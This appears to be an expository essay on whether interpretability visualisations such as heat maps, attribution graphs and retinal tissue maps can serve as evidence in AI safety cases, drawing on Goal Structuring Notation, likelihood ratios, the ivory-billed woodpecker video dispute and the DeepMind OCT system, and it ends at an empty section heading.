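# Interpretability Visualisations as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

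## Safety cases and the visual outputs of interpretability

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system in a particular setting with acceptably little risk. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do the same. Some developers now cite findings from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, when they assess a language model before release. Many interpretability methods produce pictures, such as coloured overlays, grids of weights, synthetic images, and diagrams of boxes and arrows. People who write or review safety cases therefore need to know whether such a picture can support a safety claim by itself or has to be put into words first, and if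 so, what the words leave out or add.

### What a safety case contains

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three industrial disasters, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules for particular products, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A safety case instead argues for an outcome. The developer has to explain why the system is safe enough, and reviewers start from the assumption that it is not. Following every recommended procedure or handing over test results does not provide that explanation.

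Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. They sketch one for a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. The objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system lacks the ability to do serious harm even if it tries. The evidence consists of a risk identification report, the results of an expert consultation, an evaluation report, a report by outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how later enhancements might raise its capabilities. Unlike a heat map, all of these come to the reviewer with their findings written out.

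Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the parts of a safety case more precisely. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument is the rule for getting from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. Evidence is an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts and leads directly to a claim. They sort evidence for AI systems into seven families, and interpretability results fit most obviously in the one they call mechanistic. Yet they also write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, which they give as a reason why the older style of safety case fits AI badly. These two statements are consistent only if mechanistic evidence always covers just part of a network.

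Charles Haddon-Cave, who reported on the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, judged its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in Hawkins). The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned of confirmation bias, in which authors who presume the system is safe collect evidence that agrees with them and overlook the rest. A picture that can be read in several ways is more open to that bias than a measured failure rate. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

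### Goals and solutions

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case as a diagram. According to Hawkins, the notation they use most is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). In GSN, a rectangle represents a claim, called a goal, and a circle represents a reference to evidence, called a solution. Arrows run from each goal down to the smaller goals or solutions that support it, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its start. Other shapes hold context, assumptions, justifications and descriptions of the reasoning.

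The two main shapes follow different grammatical rules, which matters for pictures. A goal must be a full sentence that can be true or false. A solution must be a noun phrase because solutions, in the Working Group's words, "make no claim". In the standard's running example, a factory press, one goal's rectangle reads "Design of press provides adequate protection features" and the solution's circle below it reads "Inspection Report". The arrow between them represents the claim that the report is sufficient to establish the goal.

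A circle labelled "Heat map for test image 14" would be valid GSN, but one labelled "Heat map shows that the model ignores the background" would break the rule, because that is a claim and belongs in a rectangle. An author can therefore cite an image as evidence without recording what it shows. The Working Group recommends that the goal directly above a solution unambiguously assert a property of the evidence item. However, this recommendation is only guidance, whereas the rule about noun phrases is part of the definition of the notation. An author can skip the assertion, draw an arrow from a large claim straight to a picture, and still have a valid diagram, although the Working Group treats too large a jump of this kind as a common error in its guidance.

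In practice, people use solutions even more loosely. Adelard, the company behind the GSN drawing tool ASCE, explains that a solution usually summarises the report it links to, whereas the Working Group advises against putting claims about the evidence into a solution. The disagreement hardly matters for a test report, because a reviewer can open the report and check the summary against it. But a summary of a picture is an interpretation, and reviewers may not challenge it because they do not expect to find a claim in a solution.

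The standard also describes how to build an argument upwards from existing evidence. The person writing the argument takes an item of evidence, asks what it demonstrates, and writes an "evidence assertion" above it. The example is a fault tree analysis, a diagram of how component failures combine to produce a hazard. The writer derives one goal from its conclusions, that the hazardous failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and another from its introduction, that the analysis followed a company standard. Fault trees are pictures too, and safety engineers have long relied on them. Unlike most interpretability pictures, they have an agreed way of being read, so two competent engineers who work through the same tree with the same input rates get the same number.

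The Working Group says in its guidance that the subject of an evidence assertion is the evidence, not the system. But its own example, "Hazardous failure rate of hazard <x> is 1E-5 per hour", has the system's failure rate as its subject. Strictly, it should say that the analysis *yields* a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. This shortcut does little harm when the method is mature, but with a heat map, a reviewer would mostly want to dispute the step from "the method scores this region highest" to "the model relies on this region".

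### Evidence items and evidential claims

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) distinguishes a piece of evidence from the claims made about it. The paper extends the safety case to goals such as fairness and explainability, so it uses the wider term "assurance case", which covers arguments of this form about any property. An evidential artefact, or evidence item, is what the case cites, such as a report, a log or an image. An evidential claim is a proposition or description of what the item contains. One item can support several claims. In the paper's example, a hospital's triage software comes with an equality impact assessment, and two separate claims about the project cite different sections of it.

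An evidential claim needs a warrant to establish anything about the system. A warrant, an idea Burr and Leslie take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the assumption that justifies the step from evidence to conclusion. For example, someone who hears a knock can conclude that a friend is at the door only if the friend was due around then. In the triage example, the evidential claim describes the results of a procedure for making the model fair, the claim about the system is that its outputs are fair, and the warrant is that the procedure was appropriate.

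An image of a neural network's internals must go through two steps before it can bear on safety. First, someone interprets the image and states an evidential claim. Then a warrant connects that claim to the system. For interpretability, the warrant is usually faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Either step can fail on its own, since a reader may describe a faithful image badly or carefully describe one that has little to do with the model.

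Burr and Leslie add that whether something counts as evidence depends partly on the recipient, who must judge that it supports a reasonable inference. A diagram that only its makers can read may therefore not count as evidence for an outside auditor.

### What the visual outputs look like

A heat map, or saliency map, is the model's input with a layer of colour over it. On a photograph, the colours commonly run from blue to red, and red marks the areas that a scoring method rates as most important to the model's output. In text, the shading appears behind words.

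An attention map shows the weights a model uses to mix information from different parts of its input. For a sentence, it is usually a square grid with the words along both sides. A darker cell means the model drew more heavily on one word while processing another. Some versions instead use lines of varying thickness between two copies of the sentence.

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until one unit of the network, a single element of its internal computation, responds strongly. The resulting images tend to look like dense, dreamlike textures of repeated curves, patches of fur or clusters of eyes, and do not depict real scenes.

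A feature display shows one feature, a direction in the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally) that researchers take to stand for one concept. It typically has a short label at the top, above text excerpts with shading on the words where the feature is active. Many displays add a bar chart of how strongly and how often the feature is active.

An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt and one output. The words of the prompt are usually at the bottom and the output at the top, with boxes between them that represent features. Arrows show the estimated influence of one feature on another. Researchers generally remove weak arrows and group similar boxes before they publish the graph.

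A heat map of a photograph contains no words, but a feature display or labelled attribution graph includes labels that a person or another language model wrote after looking at examples. Part of the translation into language has therefore happened before the display or graph reaches a safety case, often without any record of the alternative labels.

### Translation loss and translation ambiguity

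In an invented example, a phone app classifies photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The death cap, a deadly mushroom, has a pale cup at the base of its stem that foragers learn to look for. Given a photograph of a death cap in a wood, the app classifies it as poisonous. The heat map has a red patch over the base of the stem and the surrounding soil, and a fainter yellow patch on the gills.

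A cautious author writes, "The method scores the area around the base of the stem highest." This is true, but it leaves out the yellow patch, the outline of the red one and how steeply the scores fall at its edge. Translation loss is content like this, which is in the visual output but missing from the sentence. The loss may be harmless, since the yellow patch could be noise. But the gills could also decide the answer on other photographs, and a reader who has only the sentence won't know to ask about them.

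Translation ambiguity arises when one output can be put into several sentences that differ in what they imply for safety. Looking at the same map from a mushroom app, one author might write "The classifier recognises the cup" and another "The classifier responds to the soil." An app that relies on the cup is using a mark that human experts trust, but one that relies on the soil may call a death cap edible when someone photographs it on a kitchen table. Both sentences also go beyond the map, which records only scores for parts of a photograph. "Recognises", for example, describes a process inside the classifier.

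Written claims can be ambiguous too. The GSN standard gives the example "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", which has at least five correct readings according to the standard. An editor can reword a sentence until it has only one reading, but changing a heat map to remove its ambiguity produces a different piece of evidence.

### Evidence for a claim and against its rival

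The mushroom map fits both bold sentences, and a good method for weighing evidence should expose that weakness. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes such a method. Like GSN, it treats claims as propositions about the world and evidence as a pointer to some observation or experiment. It places a step called evidence incorporation between the two, which documents a human judgement that the evidence persuasively shows the claim to be true. When the evidence is a picture, this step records how somebody interpreted it.

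Bloomfield and Rushby also require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, the counterclaim, not just support the claim. In their example, the claim is that a test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether the outcome of a software test is correct, is sound. The evidence is that engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, good performance on the old version does not show how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence a weight of zero.

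Write *c* for the claim, ¬*c* for the counterclaim and *e* for the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

$$L = \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, used the logarithm of this ratio as his measure of the weight of evidence. Bayes' rule connects it to belief in the claim. The rule gives P(c | e) = P(e | c) P(c) / P(e), and the same formula holds with ¬*c* in place of *c*. Dividing one by the other cancels P(e) and leaves the odds form:

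$$\frac{P(c \mid e)}{P(\neg c \mid e)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} \times \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however vivid the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to reason from likelihoods because people usually find it easier to estimate the probability of a concrete observation given a state of the world than the probability of that state given the observation.

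Suppose an assessor starts at even odds on the claim that the app decides by the cup. She thinks the map has a 90 per cent chance of showing a red patch at the base of the stem if the claim is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false, because the soil touches the cup and the map is coarse. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the patch raises her confidence from 50 to 53 per cent. She then replaces the soil in the photograph with a plain tabletop, and the app still answers "poisonous". If that result has a 90 per cent chance when the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 4.5. Provided the two results are independent given whether the claim is true, her confidence rises to about 84 per cent. Nearly all of the increase comes from the experiment, and the map was useful mainly for suggesting which experiment to run.

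The calculation also depends on how the assessor chose to describe the map. She assigned a probability to "a red patch at the base of the stem" rather than to the whole image. A narrower description, such as a red patch that follows the outline of the cup and stops where the soil begins, would have been much less probable under the counterclaim, and so stronger evidence if the map matched it. In principle, someone could calculate a ratio for the whole image, but that would require a model of every map the method might produce under each hypothesis. In practice, the assessor picks a description, which may be a sentence or a measurement such as the share of the total score that falls inside the cup.

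Bloomfield and Rushby accept judgements of low, medium or high for most evidence and do not recommend putting numbers on it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) put numbers on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. For 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim of a fragment with only seven components, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If the components are independent and must all hold, as this calculation assumes, a single component at the mushroom assessor's 84 per cent would limit confidence in the overall claim to 84 per cent or less. Barrett and colleagues note that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence.

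### Three possible roles for a picture

A visual output might support a claim directly. Some philosophers argue that an image can itself be a premise, in which case the sentence above the circle in a GSN diagram is a convenience for the reader. This would work in a safety case only if competent reviewers who looked at the same output arrived at the same claim, much as engineers do with a fault tree.

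Another position is that a written claim must replace the visual output. The evidence would then be that claim and any measurements that support it, and the picture would play no further part in the argument. Reviewers would have a definite statement they could test and reject, but they would have no way to notice what was lost in putting the picture into words.

A safety case can also keep the visual output so that a reviewer can check a written claim against it. The claim makes the argument, but a second reader may look at the picture and object that the author left out the yellow patch or never ruled out the soil. Keeping the picture is worthwhile only if looking at it could prove the claim wrong. On the mushroom map, a reviewer could reject "The classifier looks only at the gills" at a glance, but she could not rule out either the cup or the soil.

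## Whether an image can be a premise: the woodpecker video

The choice between the cup and the soil has a counterpart in ornithology, where two teams of experts studied the same few seconds of video and identified the bird differently. Philosophers who study argumentation have since used the case to ask what a picture contributes to an argument.

### Four seconds of video

The ivory-billed woodpecker is, or was, one of the largest woodpeckers in the world. It lived in the old lowland forests of the south-eastern United States and declined as loggers felled the trees and collectors shot the birds. The last conclusive record of a living one there dated from 1944. In 2005, Fitzpatrick, Lammertink and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that the species had survived in eastern Arkansas (*Ivory-Billed Woodpecker (Campephilus principalis) Persists in Continental North America*). Their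 evidence was seven brief sightings, which nobody else could check, some inconclusive sound recordings, and a video.

M. D. Luneau had recorded the video on 25 April 2004, as a canoe approached a large woodpecker on a tree trunk and the bird fled. The bird stays in view for four seconds, fills a small part of the frame, and is out of focus and blurred by motion. The question was whether it could be a pileated woodpecker, a slightly smaller black-and-white species common in the area, rather than an ivory-bill. An ivory-bill has white on the rear edge of its wings and white stripes on its back, and a pileated woodpecker is black in both places.

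Fitzpatrick and colleagues turned the images into statements about five features:

1. **Size.** From the bend of the wing to the tip of the tail, the bird on the trunk measured at least 34 to 38 cm, judged against the diameter of the tree. That is too long for a pileated woodpecker.
2. **Wing at rest.** The wing, just starting to open, has a large white area at the rear with a sharp black border in front of it.
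3. **Wing in flight.** The bird completes 11 wingbeats in 1.2 seconds, and in all the visible ones the rear of the wing looks white both above and below.
4. **Back.** White plumage is visible between the wings as the bird climbs.
5. **Perched bird.** More than 20 seconds before the flight, a blurry white object with black above and below it is visible on a nearby trunk. The team took it for a large woodpecker, and a life-sized model on the same trunk produced a similar image.

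They left out wingspan and speed of flight as decisive features, partly because they had too little data on pileated woodpeckers to compare.

In *Comment on "Ivory-billed Woodpecker (Campephilus principalis) Persists in Continental North America"* (2006), Sibley, Bevier and colleagues used the same video, which members of the first team had given them, and concluded that it fitted an ordinary pileated woodpecker. Much of the disagreement was about posture. Beside the key frame, Fitzpatrick and colleagues had printed a sketch that showed the bird upright on the trunk and the white patch as the upper side of a nearly folded wing. Sibley and colleagues drew a bird that had already spread its wings, with the underside of one facing the camera. A pileated woodpecker has a lot of white on that side. If they are right about the posture, these frames can't show the bird's size or its wing pattern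 at rest.

Sibley and colleagues also measured the white patch at 20 to 22 cm, using the first team's scale. The white on eight ivory-bill specimens with closed wings averaged 14 cm and never exceeded 16 cm. It measured 18.5 and 20.5 cm under the spread wings of two pileated specimens. These figures are weak evidence for the pileated woodpecker. Sibley and colleagues warned that the blur makes every measurement unreliable, and they had not measured ivory-bill wings partly open, the position the first team had described.

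They had other explanations for the remaining features. A camera behind a flying bird sees the underside of both wings on the downstroke, which is when the white flashes appear. On the upstroke, when an ivory-bill's white rear feathers should be obvious, the wings look mostly dark. The white on the back was a few pixels. Patterns similar to the perched bird occur elsewhere in the video, and one looks like a cluster of young leaves.

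Fitzpatrick and colleagues had compared the bird with video of pileated woodpeckers and with painted wooden models, and saw the black rear edge in both, but stiff wooden wings do not twist and flex like real ones. Collinson (2007), in *Video analysis of the escape flight of Pileated Woodpecker Dryocopus pileatus*, used footage of four escape flights that David Nolin filmed by startling pileated woodpeckers at a feeder in Ohio. Collinson compared 36 frames from one flight with the matching images from Arkansas and found similarities in every one. The black rear edge of the wing was often hard to see and sometimes vanished. In one flight the first four wingbeats averaged 8.6 per second, the same rate as the Arkansas bird's and faster than Fitzpatrick's team had thought a pileated woodpecker could manage.

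The match was imperfect because the Ohio birds soon slowed to land, while the Arkansas bird kept up its pace for at least eight wingbeats. Collinson also conceded that the white on the back was the best evidence against an ordinary pileated woodpecker. He still concluded that the bird was most likely a pileated woodpecker, and that the video by itself showed only an unidentified woodpecker.

Collinson's comparison addresses the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of getting such a video if the bird was a pileated woodpecker. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had put that probability close to zero by calling their five features diagnostic. More study of the Arkansas frames would not have corrected the estimate, because it depended on how pileated woodpeckers look in bad video, and learning that required film of birds whose species was already known.

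Whether the bird survives is still an open question. In 2021 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed declaring the ivory-bill extinct, but it kept the bird under review when it removed 21 other species from legal protection in 2023 (*21 Species Delisted from the Endangered Species Act due to Extinction*). *Multiple lines of evidence suggest the persistence of the Ivory-billed Woodpecker* (2023) again argues for survival partly from video, this time from drones in Louisiana, and again treats white on the back and on the rear of the wings as signs of the species.

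### Premises, persuasion and checks

Argumentation theorists disagree about whether the frames of such a video can be part of an argument. Leo Groarke and David Birdsell hold that images can be part of one. One of Groarke's early examples was a poster showing that the chief administrators of the University of Amsterdam were all men, which he treated as support for the claim that the university needed more women. In *Depicting Visual Arguments*, Groarke puts a small copy of the image into his table of premises because he considers verbal translations "approximate, incomplete, and often open to dispute".

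In one of his examples, the Phoenix lander photographed a trench it had dug on Mars and photographed it again four Martian days later, by which time some white lumps had disappeared. NASA scientists concluded that the lumps were ice. Groarke treats the photographs as visual premises, but he also describes a later version of the argument with an extra premise in words, which ruled out other substances that might have evaporated in the sun and which the photographs could not have supplied.

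David Fleming and Ralph Johnson deny that images can be arguments. For Fleming, an argument has a claim and support for it, and is open to opposition. He thinks a picture without words cannot make a claim, so it can only support one from outside the argument. Johnson thinks that in most supposed visual arguments, the accompanying words supply the reasoning. Anthony Blair's position is closer to theirs, since he holds that the logical content of a visual argument is propositional. He concludes that a critic has to put that content into words and assess the words, and that anything else the image adds is persuasion.

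Liao and Niu (2024), in *In What Sense Do Visual Arguments Exist?*, agree with Blair's later view that a premise need not be in words but must be expressible in words. They think every image is indeterminate to some degree. A Venn diagram is less indeterminate than an advertisement, but its reader must still know the rules and be told what the circles stand for. They add that people often accept an image more readily than a correct sentence derived from it. They offer no experiment to support this claim, but if it is true, a reviewer should be more careful with a heat map than with its caption.

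None of these views fits the woodpecker dispute very well. If the frames are a premise, both teams shared that premise but drew opposite conclusions because they disagreed about a further claim, concerning the bird's posture. Blair's view fits the original paper better, since the paper converted the frames into five statements. But if those statements had contained all the logical content, Sibley and colleagues would not have needed the video to challenge them.

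Dove (2010), in *Image, Evidence, Argument*, explains why the image was needed. He agrees with the sceptics that the premises are verbal, and reconstructs the woodpecker argument with five premises, one for each feature. The image is outside the argument but can verify, corroborate or refute a premise. A critic therefore has to judge separately whether the premise would support the conclusion if it were true, which requires no picture, and whether the premise is true, which requires looking at the image. This resembles a GSN diagram in which the image is the solution and the premise is the goal above it.

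Dove words his premises so strongly, however, that no image could verify them. One is that the pattern of feathers on the flying bird's back is consistent with an ivory-bill and inconsistent with a pileated woodpecker. This packs together at least three statements:

- There is a pale blur near the middle of the bird.
- The blur is white plumage on its back.
- A pileated woodpecker would not produce such a blur in such a video.

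Anyone who looks at the frame can confirm the blur. Whether the blur is plumage on the back depends on the bird's posture, which the teams disputed. The last statement is about other birds in other videos, so this video cannot settle it. Dove says an image verifies a claim only if it is clear enough, but even a sharper image would show only how this bird looked.

### The photograph in the Doggett case

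Dove's legal example is *People v. Doggett*, a 1948 California case. A court convicted a husband and wife of a sexual act that the state then prohibited, and the only evidence was a photograph. The supporting witnesses had not seen the act and testified only that the photograph was probably authentic.

Dove sets out the prosecution's argument in three lines: if the Doggetts committed the act, they should be convicted; they committed it; so they should be convicted. The photograph verifies the second line but is not itself one of the three. He writes of such a claim, "One doesn't infer the truth of the claim from the photo, one perceives it."

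But if someone had faked the photograph, the jurors would have perceived the same thing, and the second line could have been false. They perceived what the photograph depicts. To conclude from this what the Doggetts did, they also had to believe that a camera had recorded a real event, and they got that belief from testimony, which a defence lawyer could dispute. This step was an inference, and the claim of authenticity was its warrant, in Burr and Leslie's sense.

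Dove knows that photographs need such backing. He says they work as evidence because they preserve the properties and spatial relations of objects well enough, and he compares them with the instant replays that American football referees use to check their calls. But this is a general fact about cameras, and a court also needs to know where the particular photograph came from. His account describes what happens after everyone has accepted both the reliability of cameras and the origin of the photograph.

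Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to show that it is what they claim it is. For a photograph, a witness who saw the scene can say the picture matches it. The rule also allows a party to describe the process that produced an item and show that the process gives accurate results. Only this second option is available for a heat map, because nobody can have seen what it is supposed to depict.

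The woodpecker video was too blurred to show the details by which ornithologists tell the two species apart, though nobody doubted that it was genuine. Groarke quotes Fitzpatrick himself as saying that everyone expects "a clear, unambiguous photo" as full proof that the bird exists. The Doggett jurors could recognise what they were shown, and needed the witnesses only to establish that it was authentic. Looking at a photograph can verify a claim about the world only when the photograph is authentic and viewers can recognise what it shows.

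### Diagrams, sentences and what a reader can get from them

Dove extends his account to diagrams in mathematics, which are closer to attribution graphs than photographs are. One of his examples is a figure that is meant to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A reader can check three cases against it:

$$1 = 1^2, \qquad 1 + 3 = 2^2, \qquad 1 + 3 + 5 = 3^2$$

The reader sees only these cases and infers that the pattern continues for every *n*. Someone looking at an attribution graph for one prompt makes the same kind of inference when they claim that the model handles all prompts of that kind in the same way.

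He also describes a set of figures meant to prove Pythagoras' theorem. At first, neither he nor his daughter, who was studying geometry at school, saw any connection with the theorem. He then gave her a version with arrows showing the order of the steps, and with the conclusion included. She read through it with pleasure and started asking which lines were *a*, *b* and *c*. The first version had most of the same content, but she had not been able to use it.

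Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon supplied terms for this difference in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A diagram can hold the same information as a list of sentences and still be much easier to use, because it groups related items by location and saves the reader from searching for them. This helps only readers who know how to read that kind of diagram.

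A heat map for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can contain 50,176 scores. A table of those scores would hold at least as much information as the coloured picture, but no reviewer scanning the table would notice that the high scores cluster around the base of a mushroom's stem. She would see this immediately in the picture. The picture is therefore worth keeping for finding patterns nobody has yet described. Once someone has described a pattern, a program can measure it more accurately than a person looking at colours.

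The philosopher Laura Perini gives images a larger role than Dove does. In two 2005 papers, *The Truth in Pictures* and *Visual Representations and Confirmation*, she argues that many scientific figures can be true or false, because conventions connect their visible features to what they represent. Accounts of scientific evidence that consider only sentences are therefore incomplete. If Perini is right, a heat map could be a premise. But by convention a heat map's colours stand for scores, so the premise would be about those scores and would not establish how the app classifies mushrooms.

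### From photographs to heat maps

Dove restricts his account of visual evidence outside mathematics to cases such as photographs, videos and X-rays. The fact that a computer produced a heat map does not alone exclude it from that group, because digital video is also computed, and both woodpecker teams worked with images that software had separated and enlarged. An invisible subject does not alone exclude it either, because an X-ray can verify that a bone inside a living arm is broken.

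X-rays can do this because surgeons and anatomists have compared such shadows with bones they could see directly. Ornithologists likewise have museum specimens, and Collinson had film of birds whose species was certain. Nobody has a similar collection of classifiers that have been directly observed relying on a cup. Someone who looks at the mushroom heat map can verify that the highest scores are around the base of the stem, and can refute the claim that all the high scores are on the gills. But they cannot verify by looking that the app relies on the cup. Unless the map is known to be faithful, they cannot even refute the claim that the app uses only the gills.

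A heat map usually lies on top of an ordinary photograph, and the scoring method adds only the colours. A reviewer who recognises the mushroom and its cup is recognising what was already in the photograph. Because the photograph is familiar, she may believe she has also recognised the app's reason for calling the mushroom poisonous, but she has no experience of what such colours look like when an app relies on a cup rather than on soil.

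A heat map is partly easier to authenticate than a photograph, because a reviewer with access to the model and the code can generate it again and confirm that nobody altered it. However, while she can rely on cameras in general to preserve the layout of a scene, she cannot assume that a heat map is faithful to the model. Some methods produce much the same map after someone replaces the model's learned values with random ones.

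Collinson's approach suggests one way to get the missing comparison. An assessor could train one mushroom classifier on photographs in which only the soil distinguishes poisonous species from edible ones, and another on photographs in which only the cup does. She would alter the photographs to confirm that each classifier had learned the intended rule, then produce heat maps for both. If both maps had a red patch at the base of the stem, the patch on the original map would barely help her decide whether the original classifier used the cup or the soil. If the maps differed consistently, she could estimate a likelihood ratio from them.

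The classifiers she trained would differ from the app in more than the rule they had learned, just as startled birds at an Ohio feeder differed from the bird in the Arkansas swamp. The app might also rely on a mixture of features she had not thought to build. Fitzpatrick and colleagues at least knew that only two species were plausible, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a neural network might classify a mushroom.

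## A retinal tissue map cited as evidence in an assurance case

An engineer can avoid some of this guesswork by building the picture into the system, so that the network making the decision receives only the picture. The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built such a system for eye scans. Two safety researchers at the University of York later used it as the worked example for a reusable assurance argument, with the picture as evidence.

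### Two networks with a map between them

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which starts from an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan. OCT uses reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina, here in 128 slices. The first network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid inside the retina, and faults such as the gap left by a blink. The result, coloured by class, is a tissue map, also called a segmentation map. The second network takes the map and gives probabilities for ten diagnoses and four referral decisions, which range from "urgent" to "observation only".

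Ophthalmologists coloured about three slices by hand in each of 877 scans, and the team trained the first network on those slices. The team then ran it on 14,884 scans and trained the second network on the resulting maps, paired with diagnoses and referral decisions from clinical review and patient records. Because parts of many scans are ambiguous even to experts, the team trained five copies of each network. Each copy of the first network produces a map of the scan, each copy of the second processes all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

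The team tested the system on 997 new patients, using later clinical records to determine the correct referral. The system was wrong for 55 of them, or 5.5 per cent. Of eight experts who had only the same scans, the best two were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 per cent of cases, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral. The team also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral without a map. Its error rate was also 5.5 per cent, so the map had no measurable effect on accuracy.

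The error rate rose to 46.6 per cent on scans from another manufacturer's machine. The first network had marked unfamiliar textures as extra retinal layers, and its five copies produced very different maps of the same eye. De Fauw and colleagues added 152 hand-coloured scans from the new machine to the first network's training data, retrained it, and left the second network unchanged. The system then made 4 errors in 116 patients, or 3.4 per cent.

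### Right method, right context, right format

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a GSN template whose top goal is that a machine learning model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Three claims support it:

- **Right method.** The method explains the right thing, and does so faithfully. If the top goal promises an account of individual decisions, for example, a summary of the model's average behaviour will not do.
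- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time, in the setting where they need it. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, whereas an accident investigator needs one only after a crash.
- **Right format.** The audience can understand the explanation in the form in which they get it.

Ward and Habli treat faithfulness separately from user satisfaction because an explanation can be convincing and wrong. They cite research on explanations computed after the fact, which found that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs but miss what caused them, or change sharply when the input changes slightly. Several quite different explanations may also match the outputs equally well.

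Ward and Habli specify that the retinal system's explanation is for retinal clinicians, who receive it in the clinic alongside each diagnosis. They use "interpretable" to mean that clinicians can follow the logic of the whole system, from scan to map to referral. They acknowledge that nobody has interpreted either network on its own. They consider the method faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's logic itself.

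One solution in their diagram is labelled "Segmentation map". The label is a noun phrase, as GSN requires, but it names a kind of output rather than a particular map. A reviewer would have to ask which patient's map the authors meant and whether anyone had checked it. The maps clinicians will rely on do not exist until patients come in for scans.

### What the map supports

The diagram attaches several claims to the map, and most of them need evidence of another kind.

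| Claim | What a map contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system produces a map with each diagnosis | One instance | Records from use in the clinic |
| Clinicians can get at the explanation where they work | Nothing | Observation of the clinic |
| The explanation is faithful to the system's process | Nothing by itself | The design, in which the second network has no other input |
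| The system's structure resembles clinical decision-making | An intermediate stage that clinicians recognise | A study of how clinicians decide |
| Clinicians understand the system's decisions | Something for them to interpret | Tests with clinicians |

A map shows where the system drew tissue boundaries in one scan. An ophthalmologist can lay it over the scan and confirm that the system marked fluid at a certain spot. She can usually also judge whether fluid is really there, because she knows what it looks like in an OCT scan. De Fauw and colleagues describe a scan with a weak signal in which some copies of the first network marked a hole in the retina by mistake. A clinician who saw that map would have grounds to reject a referral based on it, whereas the mushroom assessor had no such check.

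The test results also give some indirect support for the map's accuracy. The system skips the second network and uses the volume of marked tissue as its prediction for two conditions: drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on its surface. The chance that a patient with the condition scores higher than one without it was 97.4 per cent for drusen and 96.6 per cent for epiretinal membrane, with a majority vote of the eight experts determining who had each condition. These results are good, though they are the lowest of the ten diagnoses.

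The case is unusually strong on faithfulness. Write *x* for the scan, *f* for the first network, *g* for the second and *y* for the referral:

$$m = f(x), \qquad y = g(m)$$

The second network's only input is the tissue map *m*, so two scans that produce the same map must produce the same referral. With a heat map, the model computes *y* directly from *x* and a separate procedure produces the picture, so deleting the picture would leave the decision unchanged. An assessor can confirm from the code that the system used the tissue map, rather than having to infer it.

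Two details weaken this slightly. The system shrinks each map from 128 slices to 43 before passing it to the second network, so a clinician may see fine detail that the network never received. The system also produces five maps for each scan, so a clinician who looks at only one sees a fifth of what went into the referral.

Knowing that the second network received the whole map also does not show which parts affected its output. If a map contains both fluid and drusen, the network might have based an urgent referral on either, or on the thickness of the retina. Ward and Habli claim only that the system resembles a clinician in the order of its steps, tissue first and diagnosis second. The map is no evidence that the second network weighs the tissue as a clinician does. Even the broad resemblance is incomplete, because experts in the 2018 test did better when they also had a photograph of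 the retina and the patient's notes, neither of which the system receives.

Even a sound argument for interpretability would not establish that the system is safe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods have a valuable role in a safety case but are not sufficient on their own.

### Thirty optometrists and the maps

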